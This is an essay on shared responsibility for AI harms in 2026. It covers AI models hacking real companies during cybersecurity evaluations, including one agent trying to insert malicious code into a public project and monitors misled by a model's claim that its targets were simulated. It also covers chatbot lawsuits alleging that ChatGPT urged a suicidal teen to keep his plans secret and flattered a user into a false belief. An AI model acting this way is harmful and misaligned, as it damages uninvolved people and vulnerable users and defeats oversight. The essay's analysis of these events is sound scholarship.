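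Google's models broke into three companies in May. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, and that Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the system as real.

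Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to find security flaws and report them. These three companies may have learned something useful about their security, but they had not invited Google or been asked whether they wanted to take part.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers chose a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real web domain. The firm says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It plans to agree more clearly with customers on each test's setup.

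The parties describe the open connection slightly differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic cited both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the test environments had internet access for realism, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A misconfiguration could be one engineer's mistake, but if the source is right, the labs share responsibility for not fully agreeing on those safeguards and procedures.

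### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, itself ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which it says was common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

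Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor guide to how often a fresh run would go wrong, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It had also set up some runs so that the agent wrongly believed no permitted solution existed.

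| Incident | Supplied the model | Set up the test | Was to monitor it | Told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic | Both companies | Anthropic |
| Meta | Meta | Irregular | Irregular; Meta's part is unclear | Irregular says it made sure they were told |
| Google | Google | Irregular | Irregular; Google's part is unclear | Google says it did |
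| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI | AISI, partly through the code-sharing site GitHub |

### What a lab can hand over to a contractor

Irregular may well have made the mistake Meta described. But that would reduce Meta's responsibility for the breach only if hiring Irregular to build the test relieved Meta of its duty to make sure the test was safe.

Suppose a hospital pays a company to sterilise its surgical instruments. A batch comes back contaminated and a patient gets an infection. The company has failed at a task it accepted. But the hospital still had to choose a competent company, explain what standard the instruments must meet and check the results from time to time. If it never tested any instruments, the hospital has failed too, even though the company was also at fault.

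Goodin's account of forward-looking responsibility supports the same conclusion about a lab. If the lab delegates the job of sealing the network, it no longer has to do the job itself, but it does have to make sure that someone has done it.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. The company-wide security effort it had begun in April missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic also told its models they were offline without making sure this was true.

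Its new rules for outside testers show what checking could have involved. Testers should keep the environment off the internet by default, confirm this before every evaluation, state what is out of bounds and monitor the run as it happens. Some of this requires new software, but testing the network connection in April would not have.

A lab could object that it hires specialists because they know more about testing than it does, and that an evaluator under close supervision is no longer independent. The objection has some merit, since a lab that writes the rules for everyone who tests its models gains influence over those testers. But a lab can check that a test network is sealed without interfering with the results, and each lab would have less influence if several labs and evaluators agreed on common rules.

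A contractor's mistake can sometimes excuse a lab. If Meta had inspected the environment properly and Irregular had then reopened the connection without telling Meta, Irregular would be mostly to blame. Meta might still owe the victim compensation, as the mill owner in *Rylands v Fletcher* did when only his contractors had been careless. In its statement, Meta cites the contractor's error but does not describe any checks of its own, so the statement is not yet a reason to excuse the company.

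EDRM (2026) advises organisations that buy AI models to ask how contracts between labs and evaluators allocate responsibility, liability and indemnification (a promise to cover another party's losses). Suppose a breach costs a small business $300,000 and the lab's contract makes the evaluator pay for everything. The contract only settles which of the two finally bears the cost. The small business never signed it, so it should keep any claim it has against the lab. The promise is also worth only what the evaluator can pay. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that investors valued Irregular at $450 million in 2025, which is plenty for this claim but perhaps not for a much larger one.

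A contractor also cannot be held responsible for how the lab trained its model. When Anthropic simulated one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation applies to real systems. But all three models took the same test, so the difference presumably comes from training, which Irregular did not control.

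AISI, the evaluator, itself decided to open the connection, so it bears most of the responsibility for the lack of containment. It also had a public warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before AISI's first incident. A lab that supplies a model for such tests still has a duty to share what it knows about the danger. Anthropic halted its own cyber tests on July 23 but did not publish its findings until July 30, after AISI's runs had ended. In its July report, Anthropic mentions telling Irregular and the affected organisations in the meantime, but no other evaluators.

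### Does safety work help to sell risky products?

Some critics argue that safety research makes dangerous systems easier to build and sell, even when nothing goes wrong in the tests. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. Researchers use the technique to align models with human values, but it has arguably also been crucial to making models reliable enough to sell.

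Safer products can increase total harm if people then use many more of them. Suppose a lab releases 10 systems a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident, so it can expect 0.4 accidents a year. Safety research reduces the chance to 1 per cent, but customers now trust the systems and the lab releases 50, so the expected number rises to 0.5. In this example, the research increases expected accidents only if releases more than quadruple. Nobody seems to have reliable figures of this kind for AI, so it is hard to prove or dismiss the general claim that safety research increases harm in this way.

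In April, Anthropic paused changes to its models' training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems such as letting a model succeed by cheating. Repairing those tasks should make the models less dangerous, but it probably also makes them better at work that customers pay for. Tests of hacking ability improve a product less directly, and a bad result can delay its release. Even so, Anthropic calls them "a critical step in developing and releasing models" because it uses the results to design safeguards.

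Given Thompson's objection, a researcher cannot excuse harm she helped to cause by saying that the lab would have released the system without her. But what the lab would do without her still matters to what she should do next. If it would release just as many systems, her leaving would only make them less safe.

Publishing safety findings can also help a lab's competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may slow a race between AI developers, but they also protect Anthropic's lead and make METR's conclusions harder for the public to check.

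### Do small accidents prevent large ones?

The other charge is that safety researchers delay the public response to AI by preventing the accidents that would provoke it. Sterri and Skjelbred attribute this argument to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research to survive. People are unlikely to support a ban until they see harm, so preventing smaller accidents may leave the public complacent until a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. Animal abolitionists, among others, have faced a similar choice, and they disagree about whether better conditions on farms make it harder to end animal farming.

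The events of 2026 give the argument some support. Engadget reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in response to the incidents, and that OpenAI agreed. He would probably have won less support if every test had stayed offline.

Sterri and Skjelbred's first reply is that, morally, they doubt anyone may make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may be unnecessary. The objection is even stronger for evaluators, who have accepted the job of preventing such accidents. An evaluator who left a connection open in order to alarm the public would be using the companies on the other end without their consent. Campaigners can still draw attention to accidents that happen despite everyone's efforts, without anyone neglecting prevention.

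This objection is weaker coming from Sterri and Skjelbred, because their own strategy also allows harm. They propose using public anger about jobs lost to automation to win a ban, and in the short run would even consider opposing measures that soften the losses. They admit this is ethically dubious but think it more acceptable than allowing accidents, since society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines.

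They also doubt that letting accidents happen would work. Accidents are unpredictable, and people disagree about what they mean. Companies may describe a small one as a fixable glitch, and Meta's talk of a misconfiguration fits this worry. A nearly catastrophic one may come too late for a ban to help. Or there may be no warning, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. In that case, waiting for accidents would achieve nothing, and preventing small ones would not deprive the public of a warning.

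The argument also assumes that the public will hear about accidents if researchers don't prevent them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches, and the public learned of them because Anthropic's staff searched their own records. Google's breaches remained secret for about four months. Safety researchers often have to find an accident before it can serve as a warning, and many of their methods for finding accidents also help prevent them.

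Sterri and Skjelbred argue that prevention has two further advantages. People who did nothing to stop an accident will struggle to campaign on it convincingly, and preventing minor accidents teaches researchers how to prevent catastrophic ones. But the lessons do not always carry over. Anthropic tested new monitors on its July incidents and found that monitors relying on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they treated the model's claim that the targets were simulated as true.

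## Deaths after chatbot conversations, and the blaming of users

Claude and Gemini models entered the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. But when a chatbot's user comes to harm, the developer can argue that the user chose to use the product and broke its rules, or that someone closer to the user should have been watching. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025.

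### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about his life. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. They bring both claims under negligence and strict liability. The defendants are several OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, up to ten unidentified employees, and up to ten unidentified investors, who may have profited from ChatGPT without working on it.

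The Raines call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that it urged him to keep his intentions secret. Orlins, a public defender and critic of OpenAI, gives more of their figures in a commentary, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but the conversations continued.

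The family also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its published list of subjects ChatGPT must refuse. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April. The timing does not show that the change caused the increase, because a teenager in deepening distress might have written more anyway.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that Adam's harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in PC Gamer). OpenAI's terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. According to Orlins, OpenAI also argued that Adam had no such consent and got around its safeguards by saying he was inventing a character for a story. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*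 (2025) adds that, by the company's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot as it was designed to work.

Neither side's count proves much by itself. Some of the 1,275 mentions probably came in messages that urged Adam to get help, and a hundred referrals do little good if other replies in the same conversations encouraged him. Both counts suggest, however, that the software often detected what he was talking about.

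In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to the order. The motion covered eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that coordination does not address who is right.

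National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists questions that were still open in May 2026. One is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a software-based service, and traditional product liability does not cover services. Others are whether constitutional protection of speech extends to a chatbot's words, and whether Section 230, which shields online companies from liability for what other people post, covers text generated by a company's own system. A court might have answered some of these questions in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties settled before it reached the merits.

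### What nine states want

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, which range from deceptive trade practices to public nuisance, and alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan violence and made minors dependent on it. Florida wants the court to do three main things:

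- stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them
- stop it from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent
- award damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Uthmeier has said that OpenAI and Altman may owe billions of dollars, according to AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026). At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, penalties of $1 billion would require 100,000 violations. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September, in the same case, he also asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties.

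On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) observes that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. They want changes to how ChatGPT works, particularly with young users, as well as penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That last demand concerns a different danger, which no user or parent could take precautions against.

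Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that some of the eight states also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, and that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. The states' allegations were unproven in court when they filed.

Florida's complaint makes users' responsibility part of what the state has to prove. Under the test it cites, a trade practice is unfair if the injury is substantial, the benefits do not outweigh it, and consumers "could not reasonably have avoided" it. Florida says people could not avoid the harm because OpenAI made no effort to tell them about it. OpenAI could answer that argument with a clearer warning, but a warning may be useless to a person in crisis, and it does not protect somebody whom a user attacks.

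### Passing the duty to users

There is a reasonable case for sharing the duty with users, parents and deployers. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Adults usually know their own minds better than a company with hundreds of millions of customers can, and rules strict enough for the most vulnerable user would frustrate a novelist writing about suicide. Parents know their children, and a deployer (an organisation that uses a developer's model, such as a school or clinic) knows who its users will be. The developer's duty rests partly on its knowledge and control, so the same reasoning supports giving a share of the duty to others who have them.

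Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) cite Altman's remark in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, an essay that attacks this way of thinking. They object that ChatGPT's small reminder to check important information leaves the checking to users, while its confident tone gives them little reason to check. They ask why teenagers can use an app freely if it is so misleading that it needs a warning. They also think that blaming individuals draws attention away from companies and governments, because public debate can cover only so much at once. Their evidence for this comes from arguments about climate change, so it may not apply fully to AI. But they accept that users have some responsibility, and that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from a chatbot.

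Warnings need not shift responsibility. A label that tells parents about a real danger lets them do something about it. The objection is much stronger where the product itself interferes with the user's judgment. Florida's complaint describes Allan Brooks, who never completed high school and came to believe, over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern encryption. He could have asked a mathematician, but he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and its assurances strengthened his false belief. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges. Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

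Developers were passing responsibility to users before ChatGPT existed. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI for uses such as healthcare, factories and vehicles. All six said it was useful to consider ethics but that their development practices did not do so. They agreed that no system could be free of faults, and five were concerned that theirs might cause harm. Most described a precaution they had taken, such as limiting what the system could do. But they felt that after such precautions, users were responsible for their own safety.

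The interviewees also thought their users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from seeing how the systems worked. The two views are hard to reconcile, since a person who cannot understand a system will struggle to judge when it is wrong. Vakkuri and colleagues also found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical injury and tended to ignore emotional effects, which are the main concern with chatbots.

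Vakkuri and colleagues say that their six interviews cannot show what the industry believes. All the companies were Finnish or took part through a Finnish branch. The researchers quote no interviews to support their finding about users, so it depends on their reading of the answers. The users were often professionals, such as doctors, who have training and a duty to question what a machine suggests, so leaving a decision to them is much easier to defend than leaving it to a 16-year-old.

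### Who knew, who could act and at what cost

The table applies three questions to the Raines' account of events, which OpenAI disputes. It includes a school for comparison, although there was no separate deployer between OpenAI and Adam.

| Party | What it knew | What it could do | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How it had designed ChatGPT, and what its monitoring flagged | Change the design, check ages, interrupt a conversation, alert a parent | Some lost business and engineering work; false alarms and lost privacy |
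| Adam | His own state of mind, but little about ChatGPT's design | Stop using it, or tell somebody | Little for most users, but perhaps a great deal for a teenager in crisis |
| His parents | Apparently little about the conversations | Supervise him and restrict his use | Time, and some of his privacy and trust |
| A school that gives pupils a chatbot | Their ages, and perhaps which of them are struggling | Choose a restricted version and supervise its use | Staff time and a less flexible tool |

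OpenAI could not excuse itself by arguing that a score from monitoring software is not knowledge, even if no employee ever read Adam's messages. Its ignorance would be negligent, like that of a hotel that installed smoke detectors but never connected them to an alarm.

Its better argument is that monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, of whom 1,000 are in serious danger. Its monitoring catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 9,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the developer phoned the family of every flagged user, it would reveal thousands of private conversations and could endanger a child whose parents were causing the distress. A weak signal therefore justifies only a mild response, such as offering a helpline and refusing to discuss methods. Hundreds of flags on one account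 are much stronger evidence and would justify doing more.

The terms of use are a weak defence on the question of whether the company knew of the risk. A company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm, and builds software to detect such use, can hardly call it unforeseeable. The rule about parental consent has a similar problem. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no way of checking a user's age. If so, the company left the rule unenforced, even though having the rule shows it knew children might use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

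Adam's alleged story about inventing a character matters more. If the deception worked, OpenAI is less to blame for the replies that followed. But if the monitoring still flagged his messages with high confidence, the deception failed in the part of the system that mattered most. The court may have to read the conversations to decide this.

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Suicide rarely has one cause, and it may be impossible to know whether he would have lived without the chatbot. On Porter and colleagues' account, something can be a cause without being the only one, so other causes would not clear OpenAI. If the Raines prove that ChatGPT contributed, other people may still have been able to help him.

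The argument from freedom is stronger for adults. Three of the five people whose deaths appear in the coordination motion were 23 or older, and an adult may reasonably object to a company reporting his conversations to his family. This objection counts against intrusive monitoring, but it does little to defend a design that flatters users and agrees with them, because users would be just as free without the flattery.

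The balance of responsibility also changes as more people learn of the danger. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, citing at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter came too late to count against OpenAI in Adam's case, but it makes any similar failure in 2026 harder to excuse. OpenAI introduced a system for estimating users' ages in January 2026 and offers parental controls. As parents get better information and tools, it is fair to expect more of them.

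Parents have a duty too, but it does not reduce the developer's, just as the bystander's duty to rescue the child did not excuse the man who pushed the child into the pond. When Florida announced its suit against OpenAI, a state police official said that parents must make sure their children understand what they are talking to (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state can, without contradicting itself, ask parents to take precautions from now on and hold OpenAI accountable for what has already happened.

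### When victims do the preventing

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His parents, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, say that 23 days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it never alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they have sued OpenAI in San Francisco and set up a foundation in his name. They want the company to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. His father says AI benefits humanity and will help cure cancer, but he sees no reason for it to talk to children. Matthew Raine has also campaigned and testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

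The political philosopher Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that victims of injustice can have a duty to resist it, often by alerting others, though few people would say that these parents had to act as they did. She bases this duty on the ordinary duty to assist others, which the bystander at the pond also has. Victims tend to know things about an injustice that others do not, so they may be best placed to warn the people it threatens next. She is writing about injustice and oppression, so applying her argument to a death after conversations with a commercial product extends it.

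The extension works quite well for knowledge. After a death, the family may be the only people outside the company who have read the conversations. Their position resembles that of Szilard and the other scientists who knew about the bomb. If the first family to find such conversations kept silent, other parents might have no reason to look at their own children's phones. The duty weakens as the danger becomes public. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, so one more family's silence would have kept much less from the public.

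The main argument against a duty is the burden on the family. To warn people effectively, the parents may have to publish their child's most private messages and describe the death again and again. If they sue, the company may argue in public that the child was partly at fault, as OpenAI did with Adam. Any duty to assist has limits, and Singer's weaker principle would excuse somebody who had to sacrifice this much. A family might owe a short report to a regulator or a coroner, perhaps through a friend or a lawyer, once they were able to make one, but it is very hard to believe that they owe years of campaigning. They have a right to campaign, and doing so is admirable.

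Giving victims a duty can also look like another way of moving the burden from the company to the people it harmed. If Young is right that victims share the responsibility for reform, and Nussbaum is right that people who neglect it deserve blame, we could blame grieving parents for not campaigning. One reply is that the parents do have a duty, but grief will usually excuse them from it. Another is that only some people are entitled to complain. If parents could easily have reported a serious danger and didn't, the next family might have a complaint against them, but OpenAI would not, since its own duty came first.

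If the court finds that OpenAI culpably created the danger and failed to prevent the harm, then the families who lobby for age checks or teach other parents about chatbots are doing the company's share of the work, although their own fair share was zero. They should be able to claim the cost from the company, but damages for a death normally compensate for the loss of the person, not for years spent trying to protect strangers. The families also do the work later and less well than the company could, because a developer holds the conversations while the user is alive, and his parents often read them only after his death.

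Lawsuits can prevent harm too, because they bring out evidence and can force a company to change its product. If the company offers a settlement, the family may need the money or an end to the case, but other families might gain more from a trial and a public ruling. It seems wrong to require bereaved parents to refuse the offer for the sake of strangers. State attorneys general are better placed to keep litigating, because they have accepted the job of protecting the public and can afford a case that lasts for years.

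## Lab employees who sign, stay or resign

A lab's employees can learn how a chatbot behaves while there is still time to act, whereas families often learn only after a death. Employees can also object or stop working. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of AI development. In September, one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

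### What the signers asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signers wrote that leading labs might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

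*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as it stood on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic employees and 330 from OpenAI employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. The estimate is rough because it relies on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce.

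The Decoder points out that the signers disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks having no plan for it would be negligent. The wording was vague enough for all of them to sign, and thezvi thinks getting so many names justified the vagueness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks the signers played down the danger. If experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he says, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look bad if they began by praising the better commutes it could bring.

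Signing probably carried little risk for most people, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, so some may have expected trouble.

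Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies, because it asked the government to act. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but on August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

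### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on September 8, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He believed that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of telling themselves that it was happening anyway.

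His later demands were more specific. IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reports that in October he proposed rules for New York City. In November he asked for development of the most advanced models to pause the following year so that competitors could catch up, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined protesters outside its headquarters and said the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)).

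Coxon gave up more than the people who only signed. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before the six-month mark at which employees' shares begin to vest. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* describes a talk at Stanford in November at which he called those shares "blood money" and admitted that he liked having them. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. The shares gave him a financial reason to keep quiet, since a warning that led to a slowdown could make them less valuable, though critics treated them as a mark against him.

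Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It repeated its support for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. Several of its researchers went further. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

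The announcement had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks timing explains much of the difference, because by September the public had turned against data centres. He also mentions Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon is right.

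### The right to warn

Two years earlier, in June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to encourage open criticism, and to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after those channels had failed.

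California has since enacted part of this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

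SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most product engineers. A separate California law protects any employee who reports conduct that she reasonably believes is illegal. Neither law gives much protection to someone who posts a general warning on social media. Coxon worked on pretraining and addressed the public, so SB 53 would have given him little protection if he had stayed.

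### What makes an employee complicit

An employee can be complicit only if her employer is doing something wrong, so a lab's engineers are not complicit in taking risks that are justified. But exposing people to unjustified risk is itself wrong, so engineers at a lab that does this may already be complicit, even if no disaster ever happens.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they do together when each intends to do their part in a joint undertaking, even if they don't want the result. He calls this a participatory intention. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned without any one of them. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, no airman would be responsible for the deaths. An engineer who prepares training data for a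 lab's next model has a participatory intention, but the café owner who sells her lunch does not, even though the engineer might work less well without it.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causes. They say that someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. Her contribution need not have been necessary to the wrong, as long as it could have been had events gone somewhat differently. Merely condoning a wrong, or associating with the people who commit it, is not complicity on their view, though it may be objectionable in other ways.

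Lepora and Goodin argue that a person's blame for contributing to someone else's wrong depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person acted, and how much they contributed. These factors multiply, so a tiny contribution to a terrible wrong may deserve little blame. A contribution counts for more if it is central to the wrong, close to it in the chain of events, and hard to reverse. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose further increases the blame.

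A researcher who trains the model that a lab recklessly releases is much closer to the wrong than the recruiter who hired her. Kutz could hold an accountant at the lab accountable if she sees her work as part of building the model, but Lepora and Goodin would ask whether anything she did could have affected the release. Their approach seems better at ranking employees by responsibility, while Kutz's explains why people cannot escape responsibility just because their organisation is very large.

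The events of 2026 matter most as evidence of what lab employees knew about the risk. People who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have publicly called the risk real, which makes it hard for them to plead ignorance later. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried. If he is right, the people with the most control are also the least able to claim ignorance.

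Resigning ends a person's contributions but does not undo earlier ones. Labs may still be using methods that Coxon helped develop, just as the Manhattan Project still benefited from Rotblat's work after he left.

### "Someone else would do it"

Many employees stay at a lab they have doubts about because they expect a replacement would do the same work. This expectation doesn't excuse past conduct, as Dennis Thompson has objected, but it can still be a good reason when someone is deciding what to do next.

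The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the research harder. Comparing only the results favours accepting the job. Williams thought this comparison left out George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item to be weighed. Even someone who accepts the comparison needs to know that the other chemist exists, would do more harm in the job than George, and would not do equal harm elsewhere.

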